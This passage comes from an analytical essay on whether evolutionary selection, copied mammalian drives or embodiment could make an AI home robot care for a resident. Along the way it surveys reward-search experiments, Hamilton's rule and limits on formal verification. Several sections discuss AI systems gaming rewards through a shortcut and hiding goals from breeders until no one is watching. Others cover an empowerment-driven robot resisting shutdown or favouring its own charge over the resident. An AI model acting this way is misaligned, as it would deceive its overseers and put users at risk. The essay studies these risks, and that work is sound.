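| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

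The agent whose reward matched fitness exactly ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than an agent moving at random. It got stuck because its model kept predicting food where there was none. The best reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, so the agent kept revisiting all three corridors.

This would not happen to an agent with unlimited time and an accurate model. Singh and colleagues say that a simple reward for fitness would be enough for an agent that could sense everything relevant and live long enough to learn the best behaviour. The evolved reward makes up for the agent's particular weaknesses, so the makers of the home robot should expect to evolve it again if they give the robot a better memory. A reward for novelty that once kept the robot from getting stuck might then only distract it.

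In another experiment, two boxes sat in the corners of a larger grid. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food in the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalized hunger less when a box was half open (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when the food arrived. Some other rewards made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

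The boxes stood in different corners in different worlds, so an inherited reward could not specify their location, and the agent had to learn it. The reward contained only what was true in every world, that food comes from opening boxes. In the same way, the gosling's genome can specify a rough test for a mother but not her appearance, which the gosling has to learn.

In both experiments, Singh and colleagues searched through lists of rewards using a fitness score they chose, rather than simulating births and deaths. Their results show which rewards selection would favour if it could find them, but not whether a population would reach those rewards through small mutations.

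### Fear in simulated prey

A simulation published in July 2025 comes closer to natural evolution. Its prey and predators learn during their lives and pass on their reward weights, with mutations, to their offspring. The weights cover food, the agent's own movement, the sight of prey and the sight of predators. Weights spread when the agents that carry them survive and reproduce.

Prey often evolved a negative weight on the sight of predators, which the researchers call a fear-like reward. This weight is a number used in training and doesn't imply anything about feelings. In some lineages, however, prey evolved positive weights on both predators and other prey, so they learned to approach both. Family trees from five runs show that many fearful lineages descended from lineages that had been attracted to predators. Fearful prey nearly always had a positive weight on other prey too. Fear evidently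 evolved in populations that already had a reward for approaching other prey.

The researchers suggest that a liking for predators survived because the predators, in chasing prey, also guided them towards food. The danger was also small, since predators ate only about 1 per cent of the prey in the standard setting. Other settings gave different results.

| Setting | Average number of prey | What evolved in the prey |
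|---|---|---|
| Predators with small mouths | 307.9 | Negative weight on other prey |
| Predators with medium mouths (standard) | 276.3 | Often fear, usually with a positive weight on other prey; sometimes a positive weight on predators |
| Predators with large mouths | 262.8 | Stronger fear and a stronger penalty on movement |
| Predators whose rewards do not evolve | 318.6 | Mostly fear, with a negative weight on other prey |
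| Pitfalls and no predators | 363.0 | Positive weight on pitfalls |

When predators had larger mouths, which make prey easier to catch, fear became stronger, as expected from the invented example. The result with non-evolving predators is harder to explain. These predators had reward weights close to zero and never learned to hunt well, yet fear evolved more consistently than it did against good hunters. According to the researchers, poor hunters are easier to avoid and do not drive prey towards food, so prey gain nothing by staying near them. Prey also had less reason to keep together, and the reward weight they gave one another turned negative. A shortage of food had a similar effect on that weight.

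The pitfalls stayed in one place, and hitting one damaged an agent without necessarily killing it. More than 80 per cent of the agents died by crashing into pitfalls, yet the population evolved an attraction to them. Food appeared at random across the map, but agents tended to gather in the safe areas, so the food around the pitfalls went uneaten. Agents that went there risked death but had more offspring. An engineer who had added the pitfalls to make the agents evolve caution would have got the opposite result, even though the algorithm worked correctly.

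These results show more about selection than about how a goal comes to refer to something. The agents' reward already had separate terms for the sight of prey and of predators, so evolution only had to set the sign and size of each term. An animal's genome also has to produce the detectors that recognize prey and predators. The agents could see only what was in front of them, so fear did little to protect them from a predator approaching from behind.

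Prey and predators that evolve together also keep changing the conditions for each other. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* notes that the evolution of rewards then has no clear fixed point to converge to. If the makers evolved the home robot's rewards in a simulation with other learning agents, the rewards would suit how those agents behaved at the time. Altruism or deception could evolve in the same way, if it led to more offspring.

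### Searching for rewards in 2026

Engineers usually replace births and deaths with a score for some task. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used an evolutionary search to find drives for agents in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent had four needs, which it relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. With $h_k$ for the level of need $k$, the drive and the reward were

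$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}).$$

The search adjusted twelve numbers, which set the weight of each need, how much the need was relieved when its event occurred, and how fast it grew back. The agents also received the ordinary reward for completing the task. A candidate set of numbers scored well if agents using it learned two training tasks quickly.

Agents with the selected drives also learned a task not used in the search better than agents with the task reward alone. But they solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents given a hand-designed reward for picking up keys and opening locked doors solved it in all 20. When a designer knows which events matter, rewarding them directly can evidently work much better than searching over rewards for generic events. Metoyer also found no reliable difference on the training tasks between the evolved drives and the best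 of 120 random candidates.

Metoyer then added a shortcut, an action that set every need to zero without penalty. An agent that used it at the start of an episode immediately collected a reward of 0.64, the most its drives could give in the entire episode. The average success rate over training on one task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of agents with no drives. The drives stopped helping because an agent whose needs are at zero gains nothing from picking up a key. They may have made performance worse because the need for new views kept growing back and drawing the agent to the shortcut again.

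Before running the search, Metoyer published a rule that predicted a collapse if using the shortcut at the start of an episode yielded a reward above zero, which it did with the selected drives. Publishing the rule in advance makes the result more convincing, although it comes from one set of drives on one task. The search could not have favoured drives that resisted the shortcut, because no agent in the search had access to it. The home robot would also meet many things in a real flat that its simulated ancestors had not.

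Other recent systems have language models write the reward functions as computer code. In *$R^2E$* (2026), a language model combines parts of the two best reward functions so far and makes controlled changes. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, drop the task score as well. They train an agent on each reward and test every agent on every reward. A reward survives if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than every other agent and than random behaviour. This favours goals that an agent can learn within its training time and differ from the other goals in the population. A reward for falling over could survive if no agent trained on another reward scored as high on it.

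Across four simple environments, the final populations in Habitats were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the language model that plans the search. On ten new card-game tasks, agents that chose among the behaviours from Habitats did better after 10,000 episodes than agents trained from scratch for 20,000. But in both systems the code refers to variables that the environment's programmers defined. The language model can write a reward for a robot's speed because someone has labelled that variable, whereas the home robot's learned concepts have no labels.

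### What the makers could evolve, and at what cost

The makers could simulate thousands of occupied flats, give each robot different weights on its sensor signals, and copy the robots whose residents suffered the fewest injuries. They would need to measure harm only in the simulator, where their own programmers had defined what a broken hip is. They would not have to find the concept of harm in any robot's world model, so the problem of agents A, B and C would not arise. Somebody would still have to judge whether keeping the resident off her stepladder harms her, and build that judgement into the fitness score.

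The sensors also limit what the reward can distinguish, because no weights can separate two situations that produce the same signals. A robot whose reward depends on screams and the sound of falls gets the same reward from a sleeping woman as from a silent, unconscious one. Learning helps somewhat, because the robot can come to value whatever predicts its reward. If the sound of a fall has a negative weight, the robot may learn to dry a wet floor. But it won't learn to value the resident's dignity unless indignity tends to lead to something its reward sensors register.

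Even simple rewards take many lives to evolve. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, describes nearly exhaustive searches for reward functions as quite time-consuming. In the experiment with boxes, testing 54,000 reward functions over 200 lives each would take 10.8 million lives, in a world of 36 squares. Metoyer's search for twelve numbers took 1,560 training runs of about 2 million steps each. A real robot taking one step a second would need about 99 years for this search, and would have to be allowed to fail throughout.

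Testing each candidate only a few times requires fewer simulated lives but makes the selection depend more on luck. Metoyer's search gave each candidate three runs per training task, and the three best from the evolutionary search all scored lower when he retested them with ten. The problem is much worse for rare accidents. If a set of weights led to a fatal mistake in one life out of 1,000, a robot with those weights would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 simulated lives without making it.

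## Whether evolved or copied drives would make an agent friendly

Even if the home robot's makers could simulate unlimited lives, they would have to decide what determines which robots leave copies. They could let robots survive and reproduce by their own efforts, as wild animals do. They could breed robots for behaviour that people want, as farmers breed sheepdogs. Or they could skip the selection and build in the social drives that evolution gave mammals. Someone who says that evolution could make an AI friendly may mean any of these, and they differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed.

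### Agents that survive and reproduce

Natural selection can favour altruism, which in biology means behaviour that costs the helper some offspring and gives somebody else more. The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when genes for it spread:

$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. Suppose the helper loses one offspring and the recipient gains three. For full siblings $r$ is 0.5, so $rb$ is 1.5 and the behaviour spreads. For first cousins $r$ is 0.125, so $rb$ is 0.375 and it doesn't. The home robot and the resident share no genes, so $r$ is zero, and by this rule selection would never favour a robot that gave up even one copy of itself to save her life.

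*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots that foraged in groups of eight. A robot that delivered a food item could keep the benefit or share it with the other seven. Over hundreds of generations, the rule accurately predicted how closely related the robots had to be for sharing to evolve.

In an earlier experiment from the same group, competing robots evolved to conceal the location of food. *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes foraging robots with a blue light that other robots could see. At first the robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, the light was brightest there and led others to it. Selection then favoured robots that flashed less near food. They never stopped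 completely, because a robot gained less from hiding its light as the light became a poorer guide to food. Nobody had designed the robots to conceal anything, and they didn't need to understand what their rivals knew.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, put relatedness directly into the reward of learning agents. Each agent has a genotype, which is just a list of numbers, and $h$ is the fraction of positions at which two genotypes match. When agent $i$ meets agent $j$, its reward is its own payoff plus a share of the other's:

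$$R_i = P_i + h\,P_j.$$

Helping lowers $P_i$ by $c$ and raises $P_j$ by $b$, so an agent gains from helping when $hb > c$. In one experiment, 64 agents with different six-gene genotypes played prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by not helping, although both would gain if both helped. The agents learned to help partners whose similarity $h$ was above the threshold $c/b$, but with ordinary rewards they never helped anyone.

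The result matches Hamilton's rule because the designers had written the rule into the reward. It shows that simple learners can find the best response to such a reward, but not that selection would produce the reward. Selection would favor helping in fewer cases. Two random agents in this population share half their genes on average, and Hamilton's $r$ counts only similarity above that average. An agent that shares four genes out of six with its partner has an $h$ of 0.67 but an $r$ of only about 0.33. The designed reward makes helping this partner worthwhile if $b$ is more than 1.5 times $c$, while selection would favor helping only if $b$ were more than 3 times $c$.

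Rosseau and colleagues plan to move to a richer game, where they expect agents that share no genes to be indifferent to one another while resources are plentiful. They expect agents to favour close relatives over distant ones when resources run short. They also describe how an agent related to two rival types might help one wipe out the other, to avoid losing both. The resident would be unrelated to every robot, so at best the robots would be indifferent to her.

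A designer could instead give the resident an invented genotype identical to the robot's, which would set $h$ to 1 and make the robot value her payoff as highly as its own. But in the network games a table lists everybody's payoff, and no such table exists for the resident's life. The designer would still have to specify what counts as good for her in terms the robot could use.

### Cooperation without kinship

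Unrelated animals sometimes cooperate because the favour comes back. Suppose two partners help each other every time they meet, and each meeting has a probability $w$ of leading to another. If a partner who refuses once never receives help again, steady cooperation is worth $(b-c)/(1-w)$ in total and a single refusal is worth $b$. Cooperation therefore pays when

$$wb > c.$$

If the robot loses 1 unit by helping the resident and has a 90 per cent chance of meeting her again, it gains overall as long as her help in return is worth more than about 1.11 units, for example by plugging it in or calling an engineer. But as she grows frail, she can do less for the robot and needs more from it. Once her help is worth less than what the robot loses by helping her, reciprocity gives it no reason to continue, however often they meet.

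Reputation can extend reciprocity if people refuse to help a robot that they hear has neglected someone. This only works if they find out about the neglect, and the experiment with blue lights suggests that selection would also favour robots that hid their neglect.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that neither kinship nor reciprocity is likely to protect people from AI systems that surpass them in every kind of thinking. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute his claim that AI development will involve the relevant kind of natural selection, but accept that AI systems that reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could be gravely dangerous.

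### An evolved agent's own goal

Van Hateren's theory gives another reason to doubt that self-reproducing robots would keep a goal somebody gave them. In this theory, an agent changes more when its internal estimate of its own fitness is low. According to van Hateren, raising this estimate is the agent's ultimate goal, and everything else it pursues is a sub-goal, which it can drop whenever another serves its reproduction better.

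If home robots built their own successors and could get electricity only from grateful residents, looking after people would be a useful sub-goal. But if one robot learned to draw power from the street lighting, its descendants could build more robots in the time that others spent caring for people. They would soon outnumber the others, even though none of them had turned against people.

Van Hateren expects an assigned goal to drift towards reproduction much faster in an intelligent agent than in a bacterium. A bacterium might keep the goal for a long time because it changes slowly, but an intelligent agent has to revise its sub-goals continually. He also expects successful artificial organisms to compete with living things, including humans, and occasionally to multiply into plagues. He concludes that there are compelling reasons not to build them.

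His simulations show that the mechanism can work, but not that animals contain a single estimate of fitness. He says such an estimate would be spread throughout the organism and never appear as one variable. The warning about reproduction doesn't depend on that estimate, because any inherited goal that leads an agent to have fewer offspring will tend to disappear from a population that reproduces freely.

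### A drive that nobody specified

A recent experiment shows on a small scale what selection for survival produces. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, proposes giving AI agents an internal drive, the "id", that determines whether they continue, stop or change what they are doing. A language model, the "ego", would work out how to carry this out. He tested only whether a useful drive can emerge in something too simple to reason.

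His simulated "bacteria bot" moves around a dish with a food source. A controller with 20 adjustable numbers operates the body until an internal clock runs out, and the clock runs twenty times more slowly near food. When the clock runs out, a mutated copy of one of the surviving controllers takes over the same body. No controller is rewarded for approaching food or instructed to do so, but those that keep the body near food last longer and leave more copies.

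| Situation | What happened |
|---|---|
| A rough guidance signal already brings the bot near the food | Controllers evolved a constant backward push that used no sensors |
| The guidance signal is out of date | Controllers evolved to steer by the food signal and spent 68 to 86 per cent of the time near food |
| The food signal's left and right are swapped | Controllers that could no longer evolve fell below 1 per cent; those still evolving recovered |

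Shkolnikov had expected the bots in the first situation to learn to steer. Instead, they evolved a backward push that kept the body's heading steady and left it resting just inside the feeding area. A steering controller he built by hand did better, but the push had evolved first.

The experiment provides no evidence about friendliness, because the dish contained nobody for the bot to help or harm. Each condition also had only three independent runs, though it had 2,048 parallel lineages. The experiment does show that what sustains an agent can shape a drive without anyone specifying it, and that the designer may not anticipate the result. Shkolnikov points out that the ability to replace an outdated behaviour could also remove a safe one, if breaking a safety constraint helped a larger system to persist. He proposes keeping permissions and hard constraints outside the part that adapts, and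 making sure that what sustains the system is also good for its user. He has not tested the complete system or these safeguards.

Permissions could stop a home robot from opening the front door or ordering medicine. They would do less to prevent neglect, because a robot can neglect the resident without doing anything that requires permission. It is more promising to make the robot's continued operation depend on its care for the resident, but people would then be deciding which robots continue, which is a form of breeding.

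### Breeding for the behaviour people want

Boudry and Friederich argue that the best comparison for AI development so far is the domestication of animals. Both wild and domestic animals evolve, since individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. The important difference is who controls reproduction. In many dog breeds, people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so meeker dogs have left more offspring. Competing for the chance to breed did not make dogs selfish towards people.

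If the makers copy only robots that look after their residents, a robot that neglects its resident leaves no descendants, so care can spread even though the two are unrelated and $r$ is zero. Boudry and Friederich consider two other differences between AI development and wild evolution important. Engineers introduce many variations on purpose, and companies borrow one another's improvements instead of waiting for them to pass from parent to offspring.

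They warn that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Domestication also ends if systems start copying themselves without supervision, the way feral cats breed. Even then, blind selection might not take over, because an intelligent system could plan its own successors. That would help the resident only if the system already cared about her.

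In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers using evolutionary selection to give an AI human values. He admits that evolution has produced human values at least once, but objects that a powerful search may find a design that meets the formal criteria without doing what its designers intended. He adds that running the candidates to test them could be dangerous, and that if some had minds, the search could create suffering on an enormous scale.

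Suppose the makers' simulated tests measure most kinds of harm but miss some. At first, one robot in 100 is careful only about the kinds the tests measure, and the rest are careful about every kind. The first group spends no effort on the unmeasured kinds, so 99 per cent of it passes the tests, compared with 90 per cent of the second group. If only robots that pass are copied, the ratio of the first group to the second grows by a factor of $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$ in each generation. After 50 generations the ratio has grown by a factor of about 117, and the first group makes up roughly 54 per cent of the population.

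These robots don't have to deceive anyone, but a robot that understood the tests could also behave well on purpose until its makers stopped watching. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent that deceives its breeders to protect itself must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. They say a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

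Their reply rebuts Hendrycks's claim that selection would create selfishness, but it is less reassuring to a breeder. A robot with a lasting goal its makers dislike, such as keeping the flat perfectly tidy, would have a reason to hide that goal if it knew they would otherwise discard it. Boudry and Friederich set aside such arguments, in which agents with many different goals all have reason to preserve themselves, because the arguments don't depend on natural selection.

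Breeding may also become harder to enforce as the animals become cleverer. Van Hateren notes that people control the reproduction of livestock, but he thinks agents capable of symbolic reasoning would resist such control and might sabotage the goals it imposed. He also thinks imposing such control on them would presumably be wrong.

### Whether human evolution failed

People often use human evolution to judge how well selection can instil a goal. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that selection shaped our ancestors for genetic fitness, but that humans did not start pursuing fitness once they could understand it, and even invented condoms. The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* replies that humans are an enormous success by any reasonable measure of fitness. It estimates that we have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape.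 It also argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we should find the ruins of other clever species that died out.

One commenter on the post objected that selection doesn't favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if this reduces the total. To see the difference, suppose that every animal in a population has 1.10 surviving offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 0.05 more than the others, but as it spreads it also harms everybody, until each animal loses 0.20. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene takes over. By then the average is

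$$1.10 + 0.05 - 0.20 = 0.95,$$

and the population shrinks by 5 per cent in each generation. If success means numbers, selection has failed here, although it has done exactly what it always does.

The post's author answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that the argument holds if there is some measure on which humans have not failed. Another participant noted that the world average of 2.3 children per woman is still above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, so people who want more children will gradually replace those who want fewer. A third doubted that genes would determine the outcome, because culture changes behaviour much faster than selection can respond.

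The objection is right about how selection works. Evolution may still be a useful model, because billions of people do want children and look after them well. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence, because we know of only one species that has developed technology. The post also defends evolution by how the whole species has fared, while accepting that its methods fail in many individuals, or even most. A breeder of home robots can't accept so many individual failures. If a product line of a million robots succeeds but one robot in ten neglects the person it lives with, 100,000 people are in danger.

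Contraception is the more useful part of the comparison for the robot's makers, because people kept wanting sex, a proxy for reproduction, after they found a way to have it without reproducing. Like people, a robot bred in simulated flats would have proxy drives and would find new ways to satisfy them.

### Mammalian drives as a starting point

A copied drive doesn't have to follow Hamilton's rule. Kinship helps explain why mammals evolved to care for their young, but the drive itself responds to cues such as a small face or a cry, so people also become devoted to adopted children and cats. If engineers copied this drive into a robot and nobody let robots reproduce freely, the robot could keep caring for someone unrelated to it, whether or not that helped spread its design.

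Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest that human values consist of values we share with other mammals, human thinking, and several thousand years of culture. They rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who described seven emotional systems common to mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. Sarma and Hay propose that an AI should start with a rough model based on these systems and refine it by watching people.

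An AI that already knew how mammals form attachments would need fewer examples, and so would make fewer harmful mistakes while learning. One example is a domestic robot that knows a pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on whether the resident keeps her cat as company or as food, and that stroking the cat is ten times likelier if it is company. Two observations of stroking bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favor of company. A robot that knows how mammals form attachments might start at 100 to 1, before it has seen her stroke the cat at all.

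In this example the robot uses mammalian drives to understand somebody else. Sarma and Hay also write of an AI built around a "core mammalian goal structure", which suggests that the robot would have the drives itself. A robot needs to know that the resident can be angry or frightened, but it could be dangerous if it had a rage system of its own. Even the kinder systems are selective, since a mammal that cares for its young may attack a stranger who comes near them. In Byrnes's account of human social instincts, the circuit that makes us sympathise with friends also makes us enjoy an enemy's pain.

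A designer could copy care and leave out rage, though nobody knows whether care would work normally without the other systems. Sarma and Hay report no test of their proposal, but they suggest testing it by inferring goals from videos of people and from videos of other mammals, then comparing the results. This might show whether our values have a mammalian core, but not that a machine with that core would be kind to people.

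### Care from a vulnerable body

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think designers might not have to copy care at all. They argue that it could develop in a machine with a body that can suffer damage and stop working for good:

1. Such an agent has to keep itself away from states it can't recover from.
2. The best way to do this over a long time is to keep many options open.
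3. Other agents affect which options it has, and cooperation usually creates more of them.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to protect other agents' ability to act.
5. If the others are reliable and coordinate well with it, it may come to treat them as part of itself.

They express the second step in terms of empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. In mathematical form,

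$$\text{empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s),$$

where $I$ is the information, in bits, that the choice of action $A$ carries about the later state $S'$. If every action has a predictable result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A robot that can reach eight states has 3 bits, and a dead robot has none.

Suppose the resident can open doors for the robot, which doubles the number of states it can reach to 16. Her ability to walk then adds 1 bit to the robot's empowerment, so the robot has a reason to keep her from breaking a hip. It loses that reason if she becomes bedridden and can no longer open anything. If she is healthy and locks the robot in a cupboard every night, she reduces its empowerment to zero, and it has a reason to stop her.

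Christov-Moore and colleagues answer this in their fifth step, because a robot that regarded the resident as part of itself wouldn't calculate her value to it. But they expect a robot to come to regard other agents this way when those agents are reliable and coordinate well. A resident with dementia is among the people who would need the robot most, and their argument is weakest for her because she gradually becomes less predictable.

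They also argue that a vulnerable agent will learn to avoid irreversible actions. That would be a valuable habit, but the robot's own experience teaches it only which actions are irreversible for the robot. The resident's death would be permanent, yet it might leave the robot's options unchanged.

They report no experiment of their own. The most relevant one they cite involved agents that had to keep their bodies in balance to survive. Agents that could merely observe a partner's condition did not help it. They helped only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from balance. A simple drive of this kind is

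$$D = |h^* - h| + k\,|p^* - p|,$$

where $h$ is the agent's own condition, $p$ is its partner's, and $k$ sets how much the partner counts. If helping moves the agent $c$ points away from its set point and brings the partner $b$ points closer to hers, it reduces the total when

$$kb > c.$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, but a designer can choose $k$ regardless of kinship, so a robot could be made to count an unrelated woman's condition as heavily as its own. The experiment weakens the claim that vulnerability leads to care, because the agents were vulnerable whether or not they were coupled, but helped only when they were coupled.

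Christov-Moore and colleagues cite another simulation, in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a pet could move around more. The agent had no explicit aim of helping the pet. It sought variety in everything its model represented, including the pet's states, so a more mobile pet directly increased that variety.

For the home robot, the hard part is choosing $p$. A simulator can give one agent another's exact energy level, but no sensor measures the resident's welfare, so the makers would again need a proxy. If they chose her heart rate, the robot might try to keep her from dancing because dancing raises it. Changing $k$ would not fix a bad choice of $p$, since $k$ only determines how much the robot cares about $p$.

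### The cost of a machine that maintains itself

Giving a machine a stake in its own survival can also set it against people. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that the nearer danger from AI is a machine that seeks energy and reproduces as organisms do, and that it need not be intelligent. Smallpox and zebra mussels, for example, cause widespread harm without planning it. He points out that an organism's first priority is to look after itself, and that both docility and hostility come from this. In his view, a simple robot that could produce its own replacements might become an invasive species.

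He draws a comparison with biology but does not show that such a machine is close. The home robot neither reproduces nor finds its own fuel. But people and self-maintaining machines use some of the same resources, so even a robot that cares about the resident could compete with her. During a power cut, for example, a backup battery might be able to either charge the robot from 50 to 80 per cent or run a heater that would improve the resident's condition by 20 points. With $k$ equal to 1, the robot charges itself to gain the 30 points, and it runs the heater only if $k$ is above 1.5.

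A drive with a set point has a limit, since a robot that wants an 80 per cent charge stops when it has one. Empowerment, the drive to keep as many options open as possible, has no such limit, because an agent can nearly always gain more options by controlling more of its surroundings. The proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore becomes riskier when it moves from staying in balance to empowerment. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown, but reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares our priorities. They give no evidence for either claim, and a vulnerable robot also has more to lose from being switched off.

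Hossaini recommends engineering standards that limit machines' ability to take energy directly from their environment, along with audits of energy use to detect machines that have started doing so. The home robot could easily meet such a standard, since it runs on mains electricity. If the robot wanted to survive, depending on people for power would also give it a selfish reason to keep them well. But it would most need whoever paid the electricity bill, and for many residents that is a son or daughter who lives elsewhere.

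## What could be guaranteed about a self-organised agent

The home robot's makers could prove that it never draws more than a set current from the mains, because a fuse enforces that limit whatever the robot has learned. They would also like to prove that the resident will be safe. How much they can promise depends on what the promise covers and how much someone must know about the robot's world model to make it. The table lists five kinds of assurance, starting with the strongest claim.

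| Assurance | Example | What somebody has to know about the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about outcomes | The robot will never harm the resident | That a model of the flat is correct, and exactly what counts as harm in it |
| Proof about the program | The arm never receives a command above a set force | Nothing, if the rule mentions only sensor readings and motor commands |
| Bound on the probability of harm | The chance of a serious injury is below 1 in 10,000 a year | How often the model is wrong, including in unfamiliar situations |
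| Reasoned case from tests | Nobody was seriously injured in 1,000 trial households, and customers' homes are similar | That the robot will treat new situations much as it treated the tested ones |
| Better odds than otherwise | Robots that people teach in stages injure fewer residents than other robots | Only which kinds of training tend to turn out well |

Proofs and stated bounds are guarantees, but arguments from test results and claims of better odds are not. A stronger claim isn't always more useful. The proof about the arm allows no exceptions, but it covers only one of the ways the resident could get hurt, so her family would probably learn more from a trustworthy bound on serious injuries.

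### No general test for good behaviour

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argued that people should stop using words such as "guarantee" and "ensure" about the safety of general AI. His first argument concerns proofs about programs. An agent alternates between actions and sensor readings, which together make up a history $h$. The designer supplies a set $G$ of acceptable histories. The empty history belongs to $G$, and after any history in $G$ there is always an action that keeps the history in $G$, whatever the sensors read next. (Jilk's written condition is weaker. It lets the right action depend on a reading the agent hasn't received yet, but his proof needs the version given here.) A program $P$ passes if

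$$h\,P(h)\,x \in G \quad \text{for every } h \in G \text{ and every reading } x,$$

where $h\,P(h)\,x$ is the old history followed by the program's next action and the next reading. Jilk then applies Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Some robot programs pass and others fail, so nobody can write a checker that works for all of them.

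Suppose, for example, that the only forbidden act is dropping a hot pan, and that a checking program can tell whether any given robot will ever do it. Take any computer program $Q$ and build a robot that stands still while it runs $Q$, then drops a hot pan if $Q$ finishes. This robot is safe exactly when $Q$ runs for ever, so the checker could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

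The standard reply is that the makers need a proof about only one program, which they can design to make a proof possible, rather than a checker for every program. Jilk accepts this and gives the trivial example of an agent that never acts. Ammann gives a more useful example in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme. The example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with a formal proof of correctness. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

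Undecidability also requires a machine with unlimited memory. A robot with one gigabyte of memory has a finite number of possible memory states, so a checker could in principle go through them all. Nobody could check all $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states in practice, but the obstacle for a real robot is size and complexity rather than Rice's theorem.

Jilk's practical objections are therefore stronger than his theorem. Every change to the program requires a new proof, and a proof about a learning agent has to cover every series of sensor readings it might learn from. Engineers verify microprocessors, but a microprocessor's specification is stable once detailed design begins, and nobody has a stable specification for general intelligence.

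### From actions to outcomes

Jilk suggests an easier approach, a separate program between the robot's decisions and its motors, which he calls a deontological governor. It receives the history and the robot's proposed action, passes the action on if the rules allow it, and otherwise substitutes an allowed one. The makers only have to prove that the governor is correct, and the proof stays valid however much the robot learns, because learning doesn't alter the governor. They would have to revise the governor if they fitted a new sensor, and its rules would have to stop the robot from tampering with it.

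The rules refer to sensor readings and motor commands, which the makers understand from the start, so they avoid the problem of agents A, B and C. But the makers then have to describe harm in those terms. Handing the resident a tablet takes the same arm movement whether it is her blood pressure medicine or a second dose of sleeping pills. To tell these apart, the governor would need a model of what happens after the movement. Jilk argues that even physics allows only limited prediction, and that the governor would also need psychology, which is much less reliable. He concludes that nobody can give an absolute guarantee about outcomes in the world.

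Jilk also criticises proofs that cover only the part of a robot that makes decisions. As an extreme case, he imagines a component that can output "good" or "bad" but is built always to output "good". Its developers can easily prove that it does, but the proof doesn't restrict what the rest of the robot does. Real proposals for verifying a robot's reasoning prove more than this, but they leave out how it interprets its sensors. If the makers proved that the home robot never chooses a plan it has labelled harmful, Jilk would say that they had verified its intentions but not its actions, because it could still ignore an unconscious woman whom it had labelled as resting.

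Jilk's conclusion that we will largely "have to take our chances" is too gloomy. Every engineering claim about the physical world relies on a model that could be wrong. Nobody has proved that a bridge cannot fall, for example, but people have good reason to cross bridges. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

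### Agents that keep learning

In *Safe Baby AGI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015) argue that mathematical guarantees of safety are impossible for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because of learning rather than computability. AGI here means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks and surroundings, including ones its designers did not foresee. Such a system has limited knowledge and computing time, so it will make mistakes. It also has to adapt, so its behaviour depends on its experience as well as its design. Even someone with the full source code couldn't predict what it would do in the medium or long term.

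The home robot fits this description, but the conclusion is too broad. The makers can prove that the robot's arm will never exceed a certain force, even if they can't predict anything else about it. Bieger and colleagues' argument does hold for guarantees that depend on what the robot has learned, such as a guarantee that it will recognise distress.

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AGI with animals. He argues that the most anyone can achieve is an agent whose behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, and that people should expect no more from it than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. His reasons are that such an agent will meet situations nobody anticipated and that its values may change as it learns. He also argues that its body and abilities will differ so much from ours that we will typically lack shared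 concepts in which to agree on values with it. This last reason is close to the third step of the argument about reference.

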